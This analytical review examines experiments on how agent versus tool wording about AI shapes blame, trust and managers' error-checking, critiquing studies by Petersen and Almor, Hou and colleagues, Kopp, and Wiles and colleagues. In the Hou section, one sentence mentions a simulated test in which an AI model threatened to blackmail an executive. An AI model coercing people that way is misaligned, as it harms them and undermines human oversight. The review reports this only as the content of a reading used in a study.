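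Other details could have weakened the contrast. The chatbot had a doctor's title in both versions, so even the chatbot described as an instrument sounded like a professional. Both versions also ended with the victims' families preparing to sue Health A.I., so every student knew whom the families blamed.

Students gave the AI almost the same average rating after the agent version (49.9) as after the instrument version (49.1). But given the spread of the ratings, the data fit a true difference of anywhere from about 12 points lower to 13 points higher under agent wording. An effect as large as the one for the AI in the portrait story, 0.29 of a standard deviation, would be about 10 points here, and an experiment of this size would miss it more often than not.

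The students were also more divided than averages such as 49 suggest. The most common rating for the AI was 0, followed by 50 and then 100. Some students apparently thought that software cannot be responsible for anything, while others thought it could be fully responsible. The path model of blame would predict the first view among readers who think an AI must understand norms to be blamed.

Petersen and Almor therefore used a regression that relies only on the order of the ratings, not the distances between them. In that model, the effect of the wording depended on experience with AI (p = 0.032). Students with little experience held the AI more responsible after reading the agent version than after the instrument version, while more experienced students tended to hold it slightly less responsible. Petersen and Almor had predicted that the wording would affect inexperienced readers more,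 reasoning that people who do not know how AI works will adopt the text's picture of it, whereas experienced people already have their own.

Petersen and Almor take this as evidence that agentive grammar works through anthropomorphism, since knowledge of AI should make no difference if people simply read subjects as causes out of habit. The argument is indirect, because they did not ask the students how humanlike Dr. A.I. seemed. They did give the students a questionnaire on how readily they attribute minds to things in general, but the scores did not help to predict the ratings. Petersen and Almor reply that earlier studies also found this questionnaire a poor guide to how people judge specific cases. That may be true, but the anthropomorphism explanation then depends on the result for experience.

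That result needs to be replicated, because a p-value of 0.032 from 122 people is fragile evidence and a much larger study in 2026 found little effect of anthropomorphic language. Petersen and Almor defend the sample size by showing that the model's overall fit, measured by a statistic similar to the share of variation explained, had stopped changing by the time they had 122 students. But experience strongly predicted ratings of the AI regardless of wording, so the overall fit could have stabilized because of that relationship while the estimate of the wording's effect remained imprecise.

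### The company's responsibility

Some companies have already argued that they are not legally responsible for information their AI systems produce, and Petersen and Almor conclude that agent wording helps such companies. They report that students at every level of experience held Health A.I. less responsible after reading the agent version, and that the effect was stronger among the more experienced. But the company's average responsibility rating was higher after the agent version (72.1) than after the instrument version (69.3).

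The two results can differ because they come from different calculations. The averages compare everyone who read one version with everyone who read the other. The regression allows the effect of wording to change with experience, so it contains no single effect of wording:

effect of wording = b + c × experience

Here b is the effect at the level of experience that the model treats as zero, and c is how much the effect changes as the logarithm of experience rises. The "main effect" that Petersen and Almor report is a test of b, so it describes only students at that level of experience. It can have the opposite sign to the difference between the averages.

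For example, suppose agent wording made the 42 students with above-average experience rate the company 5 points lower and the other 80 rate it 7 points higher. The overall average would then be about 3 points higher under agent wording, close to the real gap, even though the wording had lowered the ratings given by a third of the students.

This explains how some students' ratings could fall without the average falling, but the average still conflicts with the claim that students at every level of experience held the company less responsible. If they had, the average should have fallen too. Chance is unlikely to have hidden the fall by putting more of the experienced students in one group, because experience was almost unrelated to ratings of the company (a correlation of −0.03).

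The regression results also fit a reversal better. For the company, the test statistics for b and c are −2.01 and 2.42. Because the signs are opposite, any effect of wording among inexperienced students must weaken as experience rises, and may reverse, but it cannot grow stronger in the same direction. The model for the AI has the same pattern of signs (−1.86 and 2.13), and there Petersen and Almor interpret it to mean that agent wording raised ratings among inexperienced students and lowered them among experienced ones.

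If both models coded the two versions the same way, the company's ratings also followed that pattern, with inexperienced students holding the company more responsible under agent wording and experienced students holding it less responsible. This would explain the averages, since most of the students had little experience. The printed p-value for b, 0.036, is also slightly off, since a statistic of −2.01 gives about 0.044. Either way, the experiment is weak support for the claim that agent wording leads people to hold companies less responsible.

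Other experiments give that claim little support when participants rate each party on its own scale. In the portrait story, participants held the technologist more responsible when the AI was described as an agent. In Joo's study with separate scales, the company's rating did not fall. Joo found that it fell only when the shares had to total 100%.

### Whether experience protects evaluators

Red-teamers and auditors know far more about AI than the average student, so the claim that experience protects people from the effects of wording matters a great deal for them. Petersen and Almor compare this protection to an inoculation, but their evidence for it is the fragile result with a p of 0.032. The quarter of students with the least experience also gave the AI an average rating of 59.6, compared with 33.8 from the quarter with the most. That difference shows that experienced students blamed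 software less in general, not that wording affected them less.

"Experienced" also overstates these students' experience. Most were in their first or second year at university. On a scale up to 100, their median self-rating was 10 and the most common answer was 0. In their graphs, Petersen and Almor class any student who scored above the mean of 19.8 as having high experience. They accept that people who work in technology could behave quite differently. Students also rated their experience after reading the story, so the wording could have influenced how knowledgeable they felt.

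The wording may also have influenced the more experienced students. If it had no effect on them, they would have given the same rating whichever report they read. Instead, they leaned towards holding the AI less responsible when the text presented it as an agent, perhaps because they noticed the wording and resisted it. An auditor who overcorrects in this way would still be judging the description as well as the failure.

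Research on factory robots provides the other evidence about experience. Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel (2022), in *How Linguistic Framing Affects Factory Workers' Initial Trust in Collaborative Robots*, studied robots that work next to people without a safety fence. They showed different descriptions online to production workers who had no experience of such robots. Petersen and Almor quote two examples of the wording. In one, a robot called Paul "waits patiently" during the lunch break, and in the other, a UR-5 "is switched to idle mode".

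Humanlike wording made the workers trust the robot more, but only when they saw it as cooperating with them rather than competing for their jobs. If the same holds for AI systems, a reviewer who sees a system as a colleague might be more open to agent wording than one who expects it to replace the team.

In a doctoral thesis on trust in robots, *Vertrauen in Roboter und dessen Beeinflussbarkeit durch sprachliches Framing*, Kopp (2022) reports the same experiment and a second one with students. The students read either a humanlike or a machinelike description and then assembled a gearbox with a real robot. The wording did not significantly change how humanlike they thought the robot was. Two students called the humanlike passages strange and distanced themselves from the wording. Kopp suggests that these two already thought of robots as machines and defended that view against a text that contradicted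 it.

Of the students, 27.9% had worked with robots, while Kopp had deliberately recruited workers who had not. Experience could therefore explain why the wording affected only the workers. But the students were also younger, more confident with technology and less negative about robots from the start. They took part in person and knew that they were about to meet the robot, which may have made the text seem unimportant. The student sample was also smaller, so the experiment had only about a 47% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one among the workers.

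The students' trust rose clearly once they worked with the robot. It rose less, but still rose, among those who saw the robot fail badly enough that the experimenter had to step in. Direct contact therefore seems to have mattered more than the description, but it did not make people more critical. An evaluator who spends weeks with a system might become immune to its marketing but also more comfortable with its failures.

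These robot results all concern trust, and none of the workers or students judged how bad an error was or who was at fault. This line of research has not tested whether professional evaluators resist the effect of agent wording. A direct test would measure participants' experience before they read any report, then give professionals and novices the same failures with randomly assigned wording.

Suppose agent wording shifted novices' judgements by 0.3 of a standard deviation and didn't affect professionals' judgements. With one judgement per person, such a test would need about 1,400 participants, half of them professionals, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. It would need considerably fewer if each person judged several failures, some described in agent wording and some in tool wording.

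## A large study that found little effect of anthropomorphic language

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which anthropomorphic language made almost no difference. Such language attributes human capacities or characteristics to something that is not human. The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States with no background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test, more than six times as many as in the medical chatbot study.

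Each participant read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, such as a magazine feature or a company's press release. Some read about large language models, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions. The anthropomorphic version used verbs associated with people and presented the AI system as the one acting. The plain version used more mechanical verbs or presented the system as something people use. For example, in one sentence of the anthropomorphic version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain version nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

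The two versions come close to agent and tool descriptions. As in the chatbot story, they are slightly unbalanced because the plain version gives companies a larger role. In the anthropomorphic text on recommendation systems, "smart engines" make predictions, while in the plain text, companies use "complex sets of algorithms" to make them.

Participants answered a survey before and after reading the articles. It covered responsibility for harms, loss of human control over AI, the replacement of human workers, the effectiveness of safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society. The questions on responsibility used six short scenarios before the articles and six different ones afterwards. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and the customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. For each scenario, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer,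 and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3), with no ties.

On average, participants ranked the user as most responsible (about 1.8), followed by the developer or deployer (2.0) and the AI system (2.2). The wording of the articles hardly affected these rankings. With the two technologies combined, the change in each party's average rank differed by only about 0.01 or 0.02 of a place between the anthropomorphic and plain versions.

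### Bayes factors

A difference close to zero does not by itself show that wording has no effect. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and ten tosses give five heads. A fair coin gives exactly five heads about 24.6% of the time, and the weighted coin about 2.6% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is a Bayes factor of about 9 in favour of the fair coin. Six heads would give a factor of only 2.3, which is too small to settle which coin it is.

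The table lists Hou and colleagues' Bayes factors in favour of wording having no effect. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive, from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong evidence.

| Question | Both technologies | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the user | 6.67 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
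| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 | 1.94 | 4.88 |
| Replacement of workers (six questions combined) | 9.17 | 3.28 | 8.76 |
| Safety testing | 7.96 | 3.08 | 6.09 |
| Effect on society | 8.21 | 6.64 | 5.32 |

When the researchers combined the data across technologies, the evidence also favoured no effect for five of the six questions about replacing workers. It was inconclusive for the sixth, which was about whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years.

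A factor of 7.32 means that the rankings of the AI system are about seven times as probable if wording has no effect as if it has one. The odds against an effect are seven to one only for someone who thought both hypotheses equally likely beforehand.

The factor also depends on the effect sizes that "no effect" is compared with. In the coin example, the alternative was a single figure, 80%. For the responsibility rankings, Hou and colleagues used a range of possible effects with a standard deviation of 0.25 of a place. Much smaller effects predict nearly the same data as no effect, so using a range this wide makes it easier to find support for "no effect". When they repeated the analysis for each technology with half that standard deviation, all six responsibility results became inconclusive. They did not repeat it for the two technologies combined, but halving the standard deviation roughly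 halves each factor, so those factors would probably stay just above 3.

Based on the combined Bayes factor, any average effect on the AI's rank is still probably less than a tenth of a place in either direction. A tenth of a place is equivalent to one reader in ten ranking the AI one place higher in every scenario.

### The text that changed opinions

Hou and colleagues also tested whether half an hour of reading could change people's answers at all, because otherwise the survey could not have detected an effect of wording. They gave a fifth group of 97 people excerpts from articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. One described a simulated test in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive.

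This group's rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The other four groups all became slightly more positive on both questions, so answering a survey twice does not by itself explain the falls.

The survey could therefore detect changes in general opinions, but this check does not show that it could detect changes in views on responsibility. After the warning text, the evidence favoured no change in the ranks of the user (4.83) and the developer or deployer (3.27), and it was inconclusive for the AI system. Perhaps people's views on responsibility are hard to shift, or perhaps a ranking is too coarse to show a shift. Someone who comes to blame the AI twice as much, but still less than the other two parties, will rank it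 third both times. The null result is so far more convincing for general opinions than for responsibility.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers adopt the language they read, which matters for red-teamers who read one another's reports. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and the researchers counted anthropomorphic phrases. The combined evidence leaned towards the two versions having the same effect, by a factor of 2.89, just short of their threshold. Participants used more of these phrases after reading the warning text. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this increase strong, but the factor they report, 2.67, is inconclusive by their own standard.

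### Earlier null and mixed results

Two earlier studies also found little effect overall. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), 954 people chose between pairs of invented AI products, including drones, tutoring apps and legal advisers. Each product had a description of fewer than 80 words. One description in each pair was anthropomorphic and the other was plain, and the researchers randomised which product got which.

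When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people picked the anthropomorphic description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a split of 51% to 49% that chance could easily produce. The results varied by product. In the first of two studies, 57% chose the anthropomorphic description for recommendation systems, but only 43% did for drones. In the second, Inie and colleagues swapped the types of anthropomorphic wording between products, and neither preference was significant. People showed a consistent preference only for personal assistants, where about 56% chose the anthropomorphic description in both studies, though one such result among eight pairs might be luck.

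Some participants also took the plain wording to mean that a product was not AI. One, who read that an email assistant used "automatic pattern matching", trusted it with their data "more than any AI". A tool description can therefore mislead people about what a product is, and a study comparing it with an agent description may partly measure that misunderstanding.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, did ask about blame. They gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI", which should care about ethical norms, or "reliable AI", which should consistently produce the expected results. Everyone then read the same three stories about driver-assistance software, with only the label and related words such as "trust" and "rely" changed. Dorsch and Deroy had predicted that the "trustworthy" label would reduce blame, but the AI's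 average blame on a five-point scale was 3.50 under that label and 3.52 under "reliable" (p = 0.74).

The label did make people more likely to agree that automotive AI "cares about our well-being" (p = 0.003). But these participants had just read that trustworthy AI should care about ethics, so they may only have been repeating that definition, as Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge.

The result for blame has a more basic problem because nothing goes wrong in any of the stories, which the study's preprint, Dorsch and Deroy (2024), gives in full. In one the software changes the route to avoid traffic, in another it parks the car, and in the third it steers around an obstacle. Under the path model there is nothing to blame anyone for, so it is hard to know what participants meant when they rated the AI's blame above the middle of the scale.

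Dorsch and Deroy's main tests also exaggerate the precision of the result. The preprint's rank-test statistic for blame is larger than is possible with 478 people, so they must have counted each person's three answers as if they came from three different people. They also found no clear difference in a second analysis that accounts for repeated answers, though with more uncertainty.

### Explaining the conflict with positive findings

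The study conflicts with earlier experiments less than it seems to. Petersen and Almor found that agent wording raised the responsibility assigned to the AI only among inexperienced students. Epstein and colleagues changed the software's role as well as its description, so wording alone may not explain their result. The restaurant-fire experiments remain the best evidence that wording alone can affect blame, but they were about a person rather than an AI.

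Part of the remaining conflict probably arises because the researchers reworded different things. Fausey and Boroditsky changed the sentence about the fire itself, and Petersen and Almor changed the account of the chatbot's bad advice. Hou and colleagues changed background reading about AI in general, then gave everyone the same descriptions of failures. Those descriptions used agent wording, such as "the chatbot gives incorrect information", so even participants who had just read eight plain pages judged a chatbot described as an agent. Half the participants in the main comparison had read about recommendation systems, but none of the failures they judged involved one.

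This seems the best explanation for the null result on responsibility, and it limits what evaluators can learn from the study. An auditor reads an incident report's description of a failure while judging it. Hou and colleagues instead tested whether the effect of earlier reading carries over to a later judgment, and found little sign that it does.

Hou and colleagues' two versions may also have been too similar to have much effect. They kept the articles natural and preserved their meaning, so even the plain text has sentences in which language models "exhibit patterns" or recommendation systems shape people's experiences. Unlike Epstein and colleagues, they did not ask readers how humanlike the systems seemed, so it is unclear whether the articles changed how readers saw AI without changing their opinions, or did neither.

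A stronger message can change how people see AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), some of the 470 participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched no video. Those who saw the companion video rated the models' mental capacities at 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The gap remained when the researchers left out the capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. But the videos differed in their claims about language models as well as their wording. Like the results for the warning text, these results suggest that changing a message's content has more effect than changing its grammar.

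In a second study by Chen and colleagues, 604 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system, and half of its answers contradicted themselves. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with the contradictory answers. That video explained how language models produce text, so this may be a benefit of learning how the system works. The result does not show that a plain label would make reviewers more careful.

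People may also have already read so much anthropomorphic language about AI that a few more pages make no difference. About 89% of Hou and colleagues' participants had used a chatbot. If so, wording should have the largest effect on people with the least experience, as Petersen and Almor reported. The other studies offer little support for this explanation. Inie and colleagues found no link between computer knowledge and a preference for anthropomorphic descriptions. Dorsch and Deroy found that people who had never used driver-assistance technology blamed the AI more, but the label did not affect them differently from other people. Hou and colleagues have published their data, which include 186 people who reported no experience with chatbots or language models, so other researchers could check whether wording affected this group more.

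Earlier studies may have overestimated the effect of wording because their samples were small, and only a fairly large difference reaches significance in a small study. This could explain much of the chatbot result, but it is a less convincing explanation for the restaurant fire result, because a replication found that effect again.

Hou and colleagues also suggest that small effects could build up over months or years of reading. This matters for professional reviewers, who may read hundreds of reports in the same style, but none of these experiments tested it. Participants finished Hou and colleagues' entire study in 38 minutes on average. Reviewers also learn more about a system as they read, which could weaken the influence of wording. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to assign reviewers to one style of report for several weeks and measure their judgements at the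 start and the end.

A single-session experiment could test whether the study found little effect because of what the researchers reworded. Participants would read either the anthropomorphic or the plain articles, then judge failures described in either agent or tool wording, rating each party on a separate scale. If people respond mainly to how a failure is described, their ratings would change with the wording of the failures but not with that of the articles.

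## Managers checking identical documents from an AI tool or an AI employee

In the experiments described so far, researchers told people what had gone wrong and asked them to judge it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instead gave 813 managers in human resources (HR) and finance the same flawed documents and asked them to find the errors. They told each manager that the documents came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. On average, managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the documents found about as many errors as those who thought the documents came from a tool.

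In the experiment's better-known result, managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts did worse when they thought an AI employee had written the drafts. About 23% of the managers surveyed worked in such firms, so this result rests on much less data than the average for all managers.

### The review task

Wiles works at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. They recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives from private companies, all of whom regularly reviewed documents like those in the experiment. In the first session, the managers answered questions about AI in their firms and checked a short document, which gave each a baseline score. About a week later, 857 returned for the experiment, and 813 of those passed an attention check.

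Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as possible, marking errors on screen. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. They first read a short introduction. In the finance version, it differed as follows.

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the documents | "you used an AI tool" | ALEX-3, "your AI employee" | Alex, "your employee" |
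| Time with the team | recently introduced | six months | six months |
| Reports to the manager | not mentioned | yes | yes |
| On the organisation chart | not mentioned | yes | yes |

### Precision, recall and F1

Someone who flags every sentence will catch all the errors, and someone who flags only one obvious mistake will raise no false alarms. A fair score has to penalise both, so Wiles and colleagues combined two measures:

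precision = real errors flagged ÷ everything flagged

recall = real errors flagged ÷ all real errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which are real errors. Precision is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, recall is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, and F1 is 0.50. A second manager flags only one passage, which is a real error, and so has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05. Both managers would score 0.53 on an ordinary average of precision and recall, but the second manager's F1 is only 0.10.

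Wiles and colleagues added up each manager's flags across all the documents they reviewed, then calculated a single F1 score. The score counts every error equally, so it does not show whether the managers missed trivial errors or serious ones.

### Second reviews and accountability

After reviewing the documents, managers could ask for someone else to check them. When asking did not affect their rewards, almost everyone did. Wiles and colleagues had expected this, so they also offered a version that put reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for a second review gained three tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors, but lost three if they had found more than half. Managers who did not ask kept the tickets they had.

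Managers who made the request were therefore betting that they had done badly. Managers in the tool group found 41% of the errors on average, so most of them would probably have won the bet, but only 46% made the request.

Managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else. Joo's study also used a fixed total, in percentages.

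The table shows the averages for all managers. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors that Wiles and colleagues report.

| Measure | AI tool group | Difference in the AI employee group | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Recall | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| Asked for the costly review | 46% | +2 points | −6 to 11 |
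| Manager's own accountability | 59 points | −1 | −7 to 4 |
| AI system's accountability | 14 points | +3 | 0 to 6 |

The employee label probably lowered the average F1 score for error detection by no more than 0.04, or about 8% of the tool group's score, if it lowered it at all. The increase in the AI's share of accountability came closest to a significant effect, falling just short at the usual 5% level.

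### Firms with AI agents on the chart

Wiles and colleagues argue that calling an AI system an employee should change behaviour only where the idea is credible. They draw on a sociological theory that people take a category for granted once an organisation builds it into its formal structure. A senior executive at a logistics company told them that the firm treats its AI system as a team member, with a job description and performance targets. A manager there might take "AI employee" literally, while one elsewhere might dismiss it as marketing.

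The label's effect depended on whether a manager had said, in the first session, that their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. Among those who had, the AI employee label lowered F1 by 0.07 (about 16%), from 0.44 in the tool group, and raised requests for the costly review by 22 percentage points, from 50%. It also led managers to assign about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. Among the other managers, all of these differences were close to zero.

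Later versions of the paper contain much the same numbers. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, cites the July version and reports a 16% fall in error detection. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a newsletter post named after the paper, cites a newer version and reports a 17% fall, with the same changes in review requests and accountability.

Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, and Dunham both explain that the label made little difference to most managers. Only a subgroup found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the 18% figure without mentioning this limit, and O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, repeats it as a general effect.

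Some accounts also present survey correlations as results of the experiment. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, writes that people given an AI employee's work worried more about being replaced and had less trust in how their workplace would use AI. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, in a summary for BCG's research institute, list eroded trust and professional identity among their experimental findings. But in the March 2026 draft of the paper, the links with trust and identity come from the survey, where managers described how their own leaders talked about AI. In the experiment, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security.

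### How well the subgroup result holds up

Wiles and colleagues recorded each manager's type of firm before assigning the labels at random, so comparing labels within the subgroup is still a proper experiment, but a small one. If the subgroup made up about the same share of the 813 managers as of the original survey, it had roughly 60 people in each of the three groups.

To claim that the chart matters, researchers need to show that the label's effect differs between the two kinds of firm, which statisticians call an interaction. The evidence for an interaction is strongest for review requests (p of about 0.004) and weaker for F1 (about 0.03). For the accountability of the manager and the AI system, the interaction is significant only at the 10% level (about 0.06 and 0.08), which is weak evidence, especially in a study with so many outcomes.

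The F1 results also leave out 100 managers who submitted no documents for scoring. They made up a similar share of each group, so leaving them out probably did not create the result. A bigger concern is that Wiles and colleagues left F1 blank for anyone who flagged nothing. A manager who approved every document without flagging anything would be the clearest case of weak oversight but would not lower the average.

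The size of the subgroup effects also depends on how Wiles and colleagues set up their regression. To gain precision, they combined the tool and human groups when estimating how managers in firms with AI agents on the chart differ from other managers. This is a problem for estimating the AI system's share of accountability, because the difference between firms appears only in the tool group. There, managers in firms with AI on the chart gave the AI system 19 points and the others gave it 12. Managers who thought a human had written the drafts gave an AI system no points in either kind of firm.

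Combining the groups shrinks that 7-point gap to about 3, so the regression estimates about 16 points for the subgroup's tool users, whose actual average was 19. Managers in the subgroup who reviewed the AI employee's drafts gave the AI system about 25 points. That is 8 or 9 points above the regression's estimate but only about 6 above the tool users' actual average. Comparing actual averages also gives smaller effects for the other outcomes.

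| Outcome in firms with AI agents on the chart | AI tool average | Published effect of the AI employee label | Rough difference from the actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Asked for the costly review | 50% | +22 points | +19 points |
| Manager's own accountability | 51 points | −9 | −5 |
| AI system's accountability | 19 points | +8 | +6 |

These approximations use rounded figures and leave out the adjustments Wiles and colleagues made for differences between managers, but they are in the same direction as the published effects. With about 60 managers in each group, chance could easily produce differences of this size in F1 or accountability. Chance is less likely to explain the rise in review requests.

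### What else the chart could stand for

Firms were not randomly assigned to put AI agents on their organization charts, so managers in the subgroup may differ from other managers in ways unrelated to credibility. Firms with AI on the chart were more likely to have over 10,000 employees (31% against 17%). Their managers were more likely than other managers to be in middle management (43% against 30%) and to use generative AI every week (85% against 77%).

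They also agreed with more of the survey's statements about their firms, including some that seem to conflict. They were more likely to say that their organisation presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%), presents it as a teammate (51% against 24%) and discourages its use (18% against 9%). Large firms may well send mixed messages. But some of these people may tend to answer yes whatever the question, in which case the chart question partly measures how carefully someone reads.

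Wiles and colleagues replaced the chart question with each of three alternatives: daily AI use, work in the technology industry, and work at a firm of more than 1,000 people. None reproduced the full pattern of weaker detection, more review requests and shifted accountability, so the chart is less likely to be only a stand-in for company size or enthusiasm for AI. A stricter check would put the chart and the alternatives in the same regression to see whether the chart still mattered after accounting for the others.

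One of these checks also produced a result that credibility does not explain. In smaller firms, the AI employee label raised the AI system's share of accountability by 5.5 points (p below 0.01). The evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence that the chart affects accountability. In larger firms, where AI agents appear on charts more often, the label raised the share by less than 1 point. Managers in small firms may be used to assigning work to particular people, or this too may be a chance finding among many comparisons.

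Researchers who can split a sample in many ways will sometimes find an effect by luck, so it matters whether they chose the split in advance. The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels, the main outcomes and an expected sample of about 790, close to the number the team obtained. The public part does not mention organisation charts, and the detailed analysis plan is private. Heil says the chart split was not the primary one the team had registered. Wiles and colleagues give a sensible theoretical reason for the split, but a new study that publicly registers it in advance would be much stronger evidence.

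### What "employee" adds to "agent"

The AI employee had a name, a manager, a place on the organization chart and six months on the team, while the tool was new. Those details could justify different amounts of checking, since most people would check new software's output more closely than the work of a colleague whose drafts they had approved for six months. The introductions also differed in who did the work. In the tool version, the manager had used the tool to draft the documents, and someone who drafted a budget has good reason to accept more accountability for it than someone who only reviewed it.

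The study therefore falls between a wording-only experiment and a role-change experiment, because the history of the work changed while the documents and their errors stayed the same.

The human employee arm helps separate these explanations. Alex also had six months on the team, a reporting line and a place on the chart, yet managers who thought Alex had written the drafts had almost exactly the same average F1 as the tool group. Tenure and a reporting line alone do not seem to weaken checking. In firms with AI on the chart, managers reviewing Alex's drafts did slightly better than the tool group and asked for fewer second reviews, though these estimates come from the same small subgroup. Krass and Dunham both report that managers checked the human's work most carefully, but this is not true of the whole sample.

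Wiles and colleagues also present a regression that compares the AI employee directly with the human employee. Its interaction for F1 is again −0.084, with a standard error of 0.039, because it is the same regression with a different baseline group. Changing the baseline changes the comparisons between groups but not the interaction, so the second analysis is not further evidence that the chart matters.

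The human arm also shows why the results for "employee" do not carry over to "agent". Alex acts and decides, and so is an agent in every ordinary sense. If thinking of an author that way made managers check less, they should have missed more of Alex's errors, but they did not.

Calling a system an employee implies more than an agent description such as "the assistant misread the record". It implies that the system has a job and a supervisor, and that somebody chose it for the post. According to Dunham, managers tend to assume that their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. A manager can assume this without believing that the system has a mind, just as people trust equipment that their employer has approved.

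The two AI introductions also had fairly similar grammar. In the tool version, the tool "uses natural language processing to generate budget materials", so the software is the subject of an active verb there too. Petersen and Almor's two stories about a medical chatbot test agent wording better, although the study measured only responsibility.

Firms can also choose labels other than "tool" and "employee". *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) argues that "tool" wrongly implies that an organisation can carry on as before, and "teammate" wrongly implies an equal partner. A manager could describe a system as an agent that acts on its own and name the person who must check its work.

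### Less careful or more lenient

A manager can miss an error by reading too quickly, or notice an odd figure and decide it is not worth raising. Only the second is a lenient judgement. Both lower recall, but they should have different effects on precision.

Suppose a manager flags 12 passages in documents with 20 errors and is right about 8, so recall is 0.40 and precision is 0.67. If the manager becomes more lenient, they will probably drop the doubtful flags first, leaving perhaps 8 flags, 7 of them correct. Recall falls to 0.35, but precision rises to 0.88. If the manager instead reads less carefully, they might flag 10 passages and be right about only 6, which lowers recall to 0.30 and precision to 0.60.

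In firms with AI on the organizational chart, the AI employee label lowered recall by about 0.07 from 0.37 and precision by about 0.08 from 0.70. A drop in both fits less careful reading better than leniency. The evidence for precision is weaker because its interaction was not significant, and the problem with the regression applies here too.

Managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts found fewer errors and asked for more help. Greater trust in ALEX-3 does not seem to be the reason, because they were no more confident in signing the drafts off. Wiles told Dunham that managers do not necessarily think the work is good, but feel that checking it is "already not my job", which would explain both results.

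Heil reports that the newest version of the paper compares this to a game of hot potato, in which each player passes the potato on before being caught with it. The details of the bet allow a kinder reading, because managers in the subgroup found few errors under either label, so asking for a second review was usually the right decision. By Wiles and colleagues' measure, the AI employee label made managers more likely to choose correctly, which meant asking if they had done badly and not asking if they had done well. This improvement may be accidental, because when most managers should ask, almost any rise in requests looks well judged. The label did not make requests fit managers' own impressions of their performance any better.

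Nobody carried out the second reviews, so the experiment cannot show whether the final documents would have been worse. A careful second reviewer might catch everything the first one missed, but the extra step might achieve little if the second reviewer also assumes that somebody else is checking.

The managers never rated how serious an error was or how much criticism its author deserved. The closest measure was the accountability question, but it covered the documents as a whole, and managers answered it without learning which errors they had missed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people judge a known failure more harshly when they think an AI employee caused it. Even if reviewers rate severity without bias, the label could still distort an evaluation, because reviewers cannot rate errors they have not found.

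### Accountability that nobody can enforce

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between whom people hold responsible and who can face consequences. One manager they interviewed said that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review or withhold its bonus, yet described its mistakes as "not on you as a human". Krass recounts that people at another firm respond to errors by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

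Kropp, one of Wiles's co-authors, told Rogelberg that an AI system cannot be accountable because it cannot be hired or fired and has no performance reviews. Some firms, including the logistics company, do set performance targets for their AI systems. A firm might repair or replace a system after a poor result, but the system has no salary or career to lose. Assigning it 25 points of accountability therefore gives it no reason to be more careful next time.

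The law deals with a similar gap for human workers through vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for harm an employee causes at work. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues, sets out the case for applying the same standard to companies that deploy AI agents. Under that standard, the company would pay for the system's mistakes regardless of how its managers divided the points.

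Other research describes responsibility moving the other way, toward the human. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) uses "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain accountable for outcomes even though an AI system now makes some or all of the decisions. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that simply pairing an employee with an AI system can make the employee seem mainly responsible. Colleagues may therefore hold a manager more accountable for ALEX-3's budget even if the manager feels less accountable for it.

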